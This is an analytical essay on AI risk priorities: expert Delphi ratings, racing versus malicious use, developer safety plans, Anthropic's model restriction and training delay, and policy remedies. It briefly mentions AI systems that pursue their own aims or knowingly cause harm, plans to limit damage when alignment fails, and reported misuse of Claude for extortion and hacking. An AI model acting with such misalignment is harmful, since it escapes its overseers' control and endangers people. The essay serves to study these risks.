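The ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks over the next five years. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The risks included "competitive dynamics," a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, and "weapons and cyberattacks," the use of AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm.

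For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Two risks can have the same average severity but different estimated chances of catastrophe. A risk given 50 points on level 3 and 50 on level 4 averages 3.5, with no estimated chance of catastrophe. A risk given 20 points on level 2, 35 on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 25 on level 5 also averages 3.5, but with an estimated 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

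| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 21.6% at most |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |

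"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, malfunction or an AI system pursuing its own aims.

The confidence intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the future is. If the experts who rated weapons and those who rated competition were independent groups, the 4.4-point difference between their estimates would have a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

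Malice and competition tie in severity, but the tie does not mean that each accounts for half of the danger, because the same disaster can belong under both headings. Competition is a condition that leads to harmful events, and an attack can be one of them. For example, a company might skip its safety tests to beat a rival, and a terrorist might then use its product to make a weapon. One expert raised their ratings for competition during the study after concluding that severe harms could often be traced back to it. Another described competition as "upstream" of many other risks on the list.

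### What counted as a catastrophe

In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable but less tangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than Bostrom's. A loss of $100 billion is about a tenth of a percent of annual world output, which exceeds $100 trillion, whereas Bostrom had in mind a fall of more than half.

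Some experts reached the financial threshold by adding up losses across many people or several years, rather than by describing a single disaster or the end of civilization. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was better off. Another treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because they would total $100 billion over five years, and believed that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that.

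The scale may also lead experts to rate attacks above competition. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching these thresholds than a gradual social change. Deaths and stolen money are easy to count after an attack, but the harm from competition depends on what the competitors eventually release.

The probabilities are probably less reliable than the comparisons between risks, because biases that affect every rating partly cancel out when the same study compares two risks. Experts judged their own expertise, and many volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, so people who worry about AI may be overrepresented. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a far worse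 catastrophe that would kill some 800 million people.

### Why attacks led the list of concerns

Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise (84 people for weapons and cyberattacks, 68 for competitive dynamics), but everyone could choose up to three top concerns from the whole list. The percentages for top concerns fit about 213 respondents, close to the 214 experts who completed all three rounds. Since competitive dynamics ranked outside the top five, at least 11 more people must have chosen weapons and cyberattacks than competitive dynamics.

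Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside their own field. An attack with a culprit may come to mind more readily than a race, as the experiments on intent would predict, but the study did not test this. Intent cannot be the whole explanation, because excessive reliance on AI, which nobody needs to intend, ranked eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

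The categories also affect the ranking. The list divides malicious use into three categories: weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, and fraud. Experts worried about malicious people in general could choose any of the three, so each would be chosen less often than a single category for malicious use. Experts worried about racing could likewise choose competition, failures of governance or power centralization. The weapons category also mixes malice with coordination failure, because it includes both lone attackers and governments that may be building autonomous weapons out of fear of each other.

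Power centralization, the second most common concern, comes closest to the view that a few powerful institutions produce most of the danger. One expert observed that the organizations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which helps them stay ahead. Such an organization may not want to hurt anyone or to escape the competition.

### What the experts expected precautions to achieve

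The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and organizations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. Their estimated chance of catastrophe from competition then fell by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 percent, and from weapons and cyberattacks by just over two fifths, from 21 to 12 percent.

This might mean that experts consider racing easier to fix. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high initial ratings can fall further, but that does not explain why competition, which started lower, fell by about as much. One expert thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics," such as creating a jointly owned insurer through which developers would police each other, set minimum standards and share safety research. The same expert was less confident about races between countries.

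However, the scenario assumes that all the developers have taken sensible precautions, and so that much of the coordination problem has been solved. In a race, the main uncertainty is often whether anyone will adopt a precaution while rivals do not, whereas with a cyberattack it may be whether the precaution will work. The 7 percent is therefore more a measure of how dangerous experts think a restrained industry would be than of how likely they think restraint is.

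Experts in the study also judged who should deal with each risk, based on each group's duty to act, ability to act and part in causing the harm. For nearly every risk, including malicious use, they gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable but much less responsible. One expert disagreed, comparing developers to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another argued that regulators are no more responsible for AI risks than judges are for crimes, since their job is to make others act.

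Saeri and colleagues call the pressure on developers a collective-action problem, because a company that slows down loses out while society benefits. That alone describes an externality. It may also be a coordination failure because, as one of the experts explained, a disaster would threaten the employees of every AI company, so each company is in danger from the others' recklessness.

### How often lists of risks include racing

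The 24 risks come from a larger project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected existing classifications of AI risks and sorted their entries by cause and by type of harm. By March 2026 it held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Coders labeled each risk as caused by a human or an AI system and as intentional or unintentional, with a further label, "other," for entries that were unclear or fitted both. The table shows the labels for intent.

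| Risk | Documents that list it | Intentional | Unintentional | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 85% | 3% | 13% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 3% | 53% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| All risks with a causal label | | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The repository calls a risk "intentional" when the harm is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal," which is much broader than malice. The category can include a company that foresees harm as a side effect of making money, or an AI system that pursues its own goals. The similar shares in the bottom row therefore don't show that the literature pays equal attention to deliberate and unintended harm. Only about 23 percent of the risks are both caused by humans and intentional, and some of those involve no wish to hurt anyone.

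The share of documents measures attention better than the share of entries, because one document may cover competitive dynamics in a single broad entry and divide cyberattacks into many narrow ones. Competitive dynamics accounts for only about 1 percent of entries, compared with 5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Neither share measures danger, because the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is. Still, experts consider competitive dynamics as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, and it appears in about a third as many documents.

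This may be partly because authors treat competition as an obstacle to safety rather than a risk in its own right. For example, the repository has no entry on competitive dynamics from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, although that report discusses competitive pressure as a difficulty in managing risk. The selection rules also matter, because Slattery and colleagues left out commentaries and documents that discuss the sources of risk only in abstract terms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay proposing the structural perspective is not among the 74 documents, and other work on incentives may be missing for similar reasons.

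### One actor and one intent

The intent labels are fairly consistent for attacks but split almost evenly for competition. The competition figures are based on only about 20 entries, so 40 percent is eight of them. Coders usually worked alone and followed the wording of each document, so some of the variation may come from how the documents were phrased. But the definition of intent would cause problems even if the coding were perfect.

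In the prisoner's dilemma, each of the two companies cuts its tests on purpose and knows that this makes an accident more likely, so a coder could call the harm intentional. A coder could also call it unintentional, because neither company wants an accident or thinks one will probably happen. Both labels omit the most important fact for preventing the accident, which is that each company would prefer joint testing to the outcome they reach.

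The label for the responsible party is similarly imprecise, since "human" can mean one hacker, one company or five competing governments. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between a human and an AI system oversimplifies harms that arise from interaction between the two. The choice also hides the interaction among humans that a race requires. The repository's separate classification by type of harm includes racing as a category, but it puts each entry under a single heading. An attack made possible by a rushed release could therefore be listed under weapons, with no mention of the rush.

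This can affect the choice of remedy. Slattery and colleagues suggest regulators could use training requirements to address risks caused by human decisions and technical standards to address risks caused by AI systems. Training may help an engineer who does not understand a danger, but it does little for an engineer whose company will lose its market if it waits. A technical standard could help in that case, though mainly because it would bind the company's rivals too.

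*Astra* (2026), another classification of AI risks, also names a responsible party for each risk, but it can leave out institutions. It assigns responsibility to the "AI System" when a system fails because its makers adapted it poorly to local conditions, and to the "End User" when someone uses a system to create a deepfake. The organization that built and released the system is missing from both examples, although the experts in the Delphi study would have given it much of the responsibility.

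### Why a developer's safety plan concentrates on adversaries

People may recognize structural risk without planning for it. Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan (Shah et al.) divides the ways AI could severely harm humanity into four areas: misuse; misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; mistakes, in which it causes harm without realizing it; and structural risks.

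The plan's strategy covers only misuse, where it treats the user as an adversary, and misalignment, where it treats the AI system as one. For misuse, the company would test whether a model has dangerous abilities, restrict who can use them, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model from theft. For misalignment, it would try to train the model to behave as intended and limit the damage if that training fails.

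Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones unlikely. They leave out structural risks because they see them as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own solution, and as much harder for a developer to address, since solutions often require new norms or institutions. They add that some of their technical work could still help, since regulators can demand more of AI systems once developers know how to train them to meet complicated requirements. They also want broader agreement on safety standards, to prevent competition from causing a "race to the bottom."

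This is a sensible division of labor for a technical paper, because engineers can build filters for dangerous requests but cannot negotiate treaties. A company can also delay a release, share safety research or support rules that would bind its competitors. If every developer plans only for what it can do alone, they may all treat a race as someone else's responsibility, even if they all consider it dangerous.

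The definitions of misuse and misalignment also depend on the developer's intentions. A government that builds an AI weapon and uses it as planned commits no misuse in this sense, because the harm is not against the developer's wishes. A company that knowingly releases a dangerous product when it could safely have waited does not fit the structural category, because a different decision by that company would have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues say their four areas are not exhaustive. The cases these areas miss include some of those that matter most to critics of powerful institutions.

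### Looking for hazards and missing vulnerability

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that research on existential risk concentrates too much on hazards, the discrete events that could start a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The damage also depends on vulnerability, the weaknesses that let a hazard do harm, and on exposure, how much of society the hazard reaches. Several undramatic weaknesses could therefore combine to cause a disaster, even if none of them seemed serious enough for a list of major dangers.

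A search for hazards can miss measures that reduce deaths from several hazards at once. Suppose three unrelated hazards each have a 1 percent chance of striking in any year, and each would kill a million people. Together they cause 30,000 expected deaths a year. Eliminating one reduces this to 20,000. Measures that halve the deaths from all three, such as food reserves and spare hospital capacity, reduce it to 15,000, and they work whether the cause is a terrorist, a race or an accident.

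One expert in the Delphi study reasoned similarly about cyberattacks, comparing them to earthquakes, which people in some regions cannot stop but have learned to prepare for and recover from. The experts also put information, finance and national security near the top when asked which groups and industries were most vulnerable. Their answers help show where protection is needed, but not which protection would work.

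Liu, Lauta and Maas warned that efforts against the most spectacular hazards could leave society more susceptible to other disasters. Their own focus on vulnerabilities does not by itself tell a government what to fix first, because almost any weakness in society can count as one. Preparation is also little use against a hazard that leaves no survivors.

### What the public fears

Opinion polls show that many people want AI companies to be careful, but often don't show whether those people are more afraid of bad actors or of a race. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use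 against the United States, so people who chose it may have feared terrorists, racing or both. Those who preferred speed may also have feared a malicious actor, if they expected a hostile government to misuse powerful AI after developing it first.

Gallup's 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization, avoided that mixture but did not identify the source of the fear. About 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. They could have given that answer out of concern about criminals, careless companies, faulty products or lost privacy.

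Surveys of specialists can also leave out relevant risks. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. About 73 percent said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern. The scenarios did not include a race among developers, so the researchers could not say whether that worried them more.

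In a fair comparison, people would rate an attack and a race separately, in random order, with the same number of deaths described in both cases. The comparison should also distinguish races between companies from races between countries, because many people who would like two companies to slow down might still want their own country to stay ahead of a rival.

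## What AI developers do under competition and against misuse

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept a new model from the public because attackers might misuse it. In November it announced that it had delayed training its next model to make it safer. Actions like these are better evidence of a company's priorities than its leaders' opinions, because acting usually requires giving up more than stating an opinion does. But one action can fit several motives, and most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the company itself.

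### Counts of deliberate misuse

Developers regularly report on customers they have caught doing harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in its October 2025 threat report that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert propagandists. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. That November, the company said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases.

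In a more alarming case from September 2026, Anthropic blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026).

These figures show that deliberate misuse happens, but not how common it is. They count networks, victims, targets and accounts, which can't sensibly be added together. A company sees only its own customers, so the figures leave out anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. A rising count may also mean better detection rather than more criminals.

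People with rare intentions, such as building a weapon, are especially hard to count. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 want to build a weapon, and its filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others. It would then flag about 1,090 people, of whom about 1,000 are harmless. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but a biologist's questions about a dangerous virus may look the same whatever the motive. Righetti's estimates imply that, without help from AI, people would try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus less than once per century. Either that rate is far too low for a world with capable AI, or most blocked accounts belonged to people who would never have made an attempt.

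The documented cases also involve fairly ordinary motives. The extortionist wanted money, and the hackers in the espionage case, if Anthropic identified them correctly, were doing a job that many governments hire people to do. The espionage was deliberate misuse, but it passes the replacement test because the government would probably hire another team if this one were arrested.

### Keeping a model from possible attackers

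In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software. In terms of Sotos's model, this limited *E*, the number of people with dangerous means, while those organizations repaired the flaws that an attacker with the same AI might find.

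The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would have reached the same ability to exploit flaws about seven months later, whatever Anthropic did with Mythos. Limiting access to a model can therefore delay attackers, but the length of the delay depends on how soon competitors catch up.

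Anthropic used only part of that time. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The dates are consistent with Anthropic having decided that the safeguards were good enough, but it may also have wanted the sales before a rival took them. Its motive for the original restriction is also unclear, because Anthropic gave up revenue but also advertised how powerful the model was. The restriction is good evidence that the company took attackers seriously enough to delay a product, though it doesn't show much about what the company would sacrifice for a longer delay.

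### An acceleration that outsiders cannot fully check

Restricting customers does not slow a company's own research, where AI systems now do much of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure AI's effect on research from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

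METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence came from an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Progress on that index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was then making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8).

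Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on hidden material.

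The explanation is reasonable, because publishing a method that speeds up research could make the whole race faster. But a company that only wanted to protect a profitable lead would also hide the method, and could give the same reason. The redactions therefore show that Anthropic considers its rivals' speed important, but not whether it is concerned about danger to the world or about its market share.

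The case for secrecy is weaker for the size of the acceleration in AI research than for its causes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the company's private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The number matters because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

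A rival would learn little about how to build a better model from the difference between "not yet 2" and "roughly 2," but it might learn how far behind it was. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that knowledge can make a close competitor more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, hidden progress makes it harder for firms to slow down together. One compromise is for an outside evaluator to see everything and publish only the conclusions, but the public then has to trust the evaluator and accept the company's choice of what to hide.

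### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, before further training shapes its behavior. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

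Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which in turn build better ones.

Forecasters soon estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project compared simulated AI progress with and without each measure. Its estimates are medians from wide distributions. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest model separately.

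| Measure | Estimate by | Expected postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 126 days |
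| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The six-week delay in pretraining sets Anthropic back so little because research continues. Its staff and existing models can keep running experiments and finding better training methods during those weeks, and the next model can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given. As an invented example, suppose the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one does. Getting it 42 days late would then lose the company about 42 × 0.06, or 2.5, days of research.

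A company that stops training large models but keeps improving its methods can catch up quickly once it resumes training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this store of unused progress an overhang.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a team that used the old model for two weeks would do one week's worth of the new model's work, so each wait would set it back a week, and five such models would set it back five weeks. But a company that waits can keep working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock say this is why even a 60-day wait would delay progress by just four months.

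The forecast of 2–3 days warrants some caution, because Lifland thinks it is slightly too low and it depends on a model of a process that has never run to completion. It also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas Amodei's stated aim was to have better security and alignment before training began. Six weeks of work on them could be valuable even if the capabilities arrived almost on schedule, for example by making a model harder to steal.

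The difference between the two numbers matters most for judging Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, while two and a half days of lost progress is about 3 percent of it. The first comparison is closer to what Anthropic's customers will notice if the next product is six weeks late, and the second is closer to the delay's effect on the race. A company can therefore make a real commercial sacrifice that hardly slows the technology.

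Critics wanted a much greater slowdown than the 14-day wait. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens the wait to slowing down to 85.

### Caught in the race, or choosing it

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of that development. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace the development of frontier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub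 Pachocki, later proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

Calls for binding rules are what we would expect from developers trapped in competition, since a rule that binds everyone would release them. But a company risks little by calling for such a rule when none is about to pass. Some of Amodei's proposals would be expensive for Anthropic if they became law. He wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model inside a company, and he opposes using a federal law to weaken companies' liability or to stop states from going further. The company's lobbying on a bill would be stronger evidence of its position than Amodei's essay.

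The opposing view is that the companies race by choice. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the labs "could choose to stop." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set an example, which gives others a reason to race too. Amodei (2026) partly concedes the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledging that a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

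Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on having a rival, and the other two would remain even if every developer could sign a binding agreement. By his own account, Anthropic would still build very powerful AI without competitors, but more slowly. The coordination failure therefore concerns the speed of development. The decision to develop the technology at all rests on a judgment about its benefits and risks, and if that judgment is too optimistic, a treaty on speed would not correct it.

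### The argument that others would be worse

Developers often defend their part in the race by saying that somebody less careful would otherwise lead it. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this defense with invented numbers. Suppose things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. A good outcome would then seem less likely if Anthropic alone stopped.

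The calculation changes if a company's presence makes its rivals hurry. Suppose Anthropic and two others are equally likely to win, and the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic wins and 60 percent if either of the others does. With Anthropic in the race, the overall chance is (80 + 60 + 60)/3, or about 67 percent, compared with 60 percent if it leaves. But if the added competition lowers every company's figure by 10 points, the chance with Anthropic in the race falls to 57 percent, and leaving becomes the better choice. The two choices are equal when competition lowers each figure by about 7 points. Nobody has measured this effect, and the dispute between Amodei and Mowshowitz is largely about its size.

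Amodei believes that Anthropic also improves its rivals through a "Race to the Top." Recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in it. If this works, caution helps companies recruit, so they gain less by cutting corners, as in the version of the prisoner's dilemma where customers avoid untested products. It works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise whatever practice they think will please their new employer.

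Every developer can defend itself by claiming to be the most careful, but they cannot all be right. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, believing this can also make a developer less careful. A company that sincerely believes its rivals would endanger the world, as one of them may correctly believe, has high enmity and therefore a reason to cut its own precautions.

### Leaving the companies, and suing them

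Some employees concluded that staying did more harm than good. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

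People who resign give up pay and influence, which makes their warnings more credible than anonymous complaints, and they know things that outsiders don't. Robinson's criticism is the more informative of the two about causes, because managers can repair a company's culture without waiting for competitors. If he is right, competition does not excuse everything that went wrong at OpenAI. But two departures are a small, self-selected sample, and the 1,386 people who signed the July statement worked at the same kind of company and asked for government help instead of leaving.

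The effect of departures on safety at the companies depends on who replaces the people who leave. When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the work went on without him. If worried employees leave one at a time, less worried ones may replace them, and the people who decide how to train a model may become more optimistic on average. But a mass departure of staff who are hard to replace could slow a company down. Bengio's appeal therefore poses a coordination problem, because each resignation does more good if others resign too.

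On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. A court order against all five would remove each company's fear that another defendant would gain ground while it waited, but not its fear of developers elsewhere. Using the warnings as evidence also gives other executives a reason to say less about dangers, since speaking frankly could cause their companies to lose a lawsuit.

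### What one company's restraint can test

Anthropic's six-week delay is only weak evidence about whether the company is trapped by competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so even a team racing as hard as it sensibly can takes more care as its lead grows. Dearnaley suspects that the leading American companies had become less afraid of Chinese competitors catching up. If so, we would expect the same delay from a racer with a comfortable lead and from a company that puts safety first. Restraint by a company that was falling behind would better distinguish the two.

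Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They could check this more reliably by looking at whether the company had scheduled a training run for November and what its computers did instead.

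The delay also cannot show whether rivals would reciprocate. If none of them slows down by January, they may want to race, doubt that Anthropic slowed down, or see no point in responding to a delay that sets Anthropic back three days. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a bolder experiment. One leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume if the others did not follow. The option to resume limits what the company can lose, and the size of the pause would make a refusal to follow easier to interpret.

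Irving rejects the blogger Scott Alexander's view that getting companies to agree to pause if others do must be easier than persuading one to pause alone. Such an agreement would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on game theory, which they seldom do. A pause by one company could also give an unclear result, since a rival might say it would have joined a longer pause or one defined differently. Still, a company that tried this would learn how many competitors had been waiting for someone else to stop first, which it can't learn from essays or models.

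The 14-day wait may become a useful test of how much competition constrains Anthropic, because the company has to repeat it with every new frontier model. Waiting will set Anthropic back more if each model speeds up research more than the last, and more still if a competitor takes the lead. If Anthropic then drops the wait, that will be evidence that competition controls its behavior. If it keeps waiting while it falls behind, it will show that a developer has more freedom to slow down, at least for two weeks at a time, than the 1,386 employees believed.

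## Which rules fit which cause, judged by treaties and controls

Restricted access, screening and detection limit what people can do, so they suit the threat from malicious actors, who respond to little else. Binding limits, liability, common standards and verification suit coordination failures because they change what competitors gain from a dangerous choice and what they know about each other. The treaties and controls of the past fifty years give some evidence of how well both kinds of remedy work, and several dangers turned out to need both.

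Liability works well against competitive pressure but badly against malice. In the prisoner's dilemma between two companies, each gains one point by cutting its tests, whatever the other does. If a court would impose a penalty of more than one point for this, testing becomes the better choice for both. If courts catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed four points. Liability is less effective when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, since a bankrupt company cannot pay. It fails against someone who wants the damage and would accept any penalty.

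### Why Bostrom pairs policing with global governance

Bostrom's two remedies address weak policing and weak global governance in the semi-anarchic default condition. He argues that deterrence could not stop the apocalyptic residual "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught," so the police would have to intercept such people before they act.

Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want destruction, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If that number is equally likely to fall in each of five ranges, from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000, then halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one range (the base-10 logarithm of 2) and makes a difference in about 6 percent of cases. Screening staff can achieve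 more while a technology is new and only people in a certain type of laboratory can use it.

In the most extreme form of policing that Bostrom imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever it flags. If the tags cost $140 per person a year, the worldwide total would be more than a trillion dollars.

The tags would not prevent a "safe first strike," because the government that runs them would be the one to strike. Bostrom adds that better control over citizens may even have made wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. Preventing such a strike requires an authority that can forbid it and inspect governments' arsenals. Climate change does not require tags either, because emissions build up slowly and a state can penalize polluters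 afterward. A pathogen that could kill billions would require both tags and an international authority, which would have to compel any state that refused to police its own people.

Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let people try an alternative. He does not judge in the paper whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

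### Cremer and Kemp's objection to surveillance

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that such proposals could produce the disasters they are supposed to prevent. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has stopped terrorist attacks in the United States. They also object that the institutions that would run the surveillance, such as militaries, huge technology firms and powerful states, are often the main creators of the hazards, or what Kemp calls "agents of doom."

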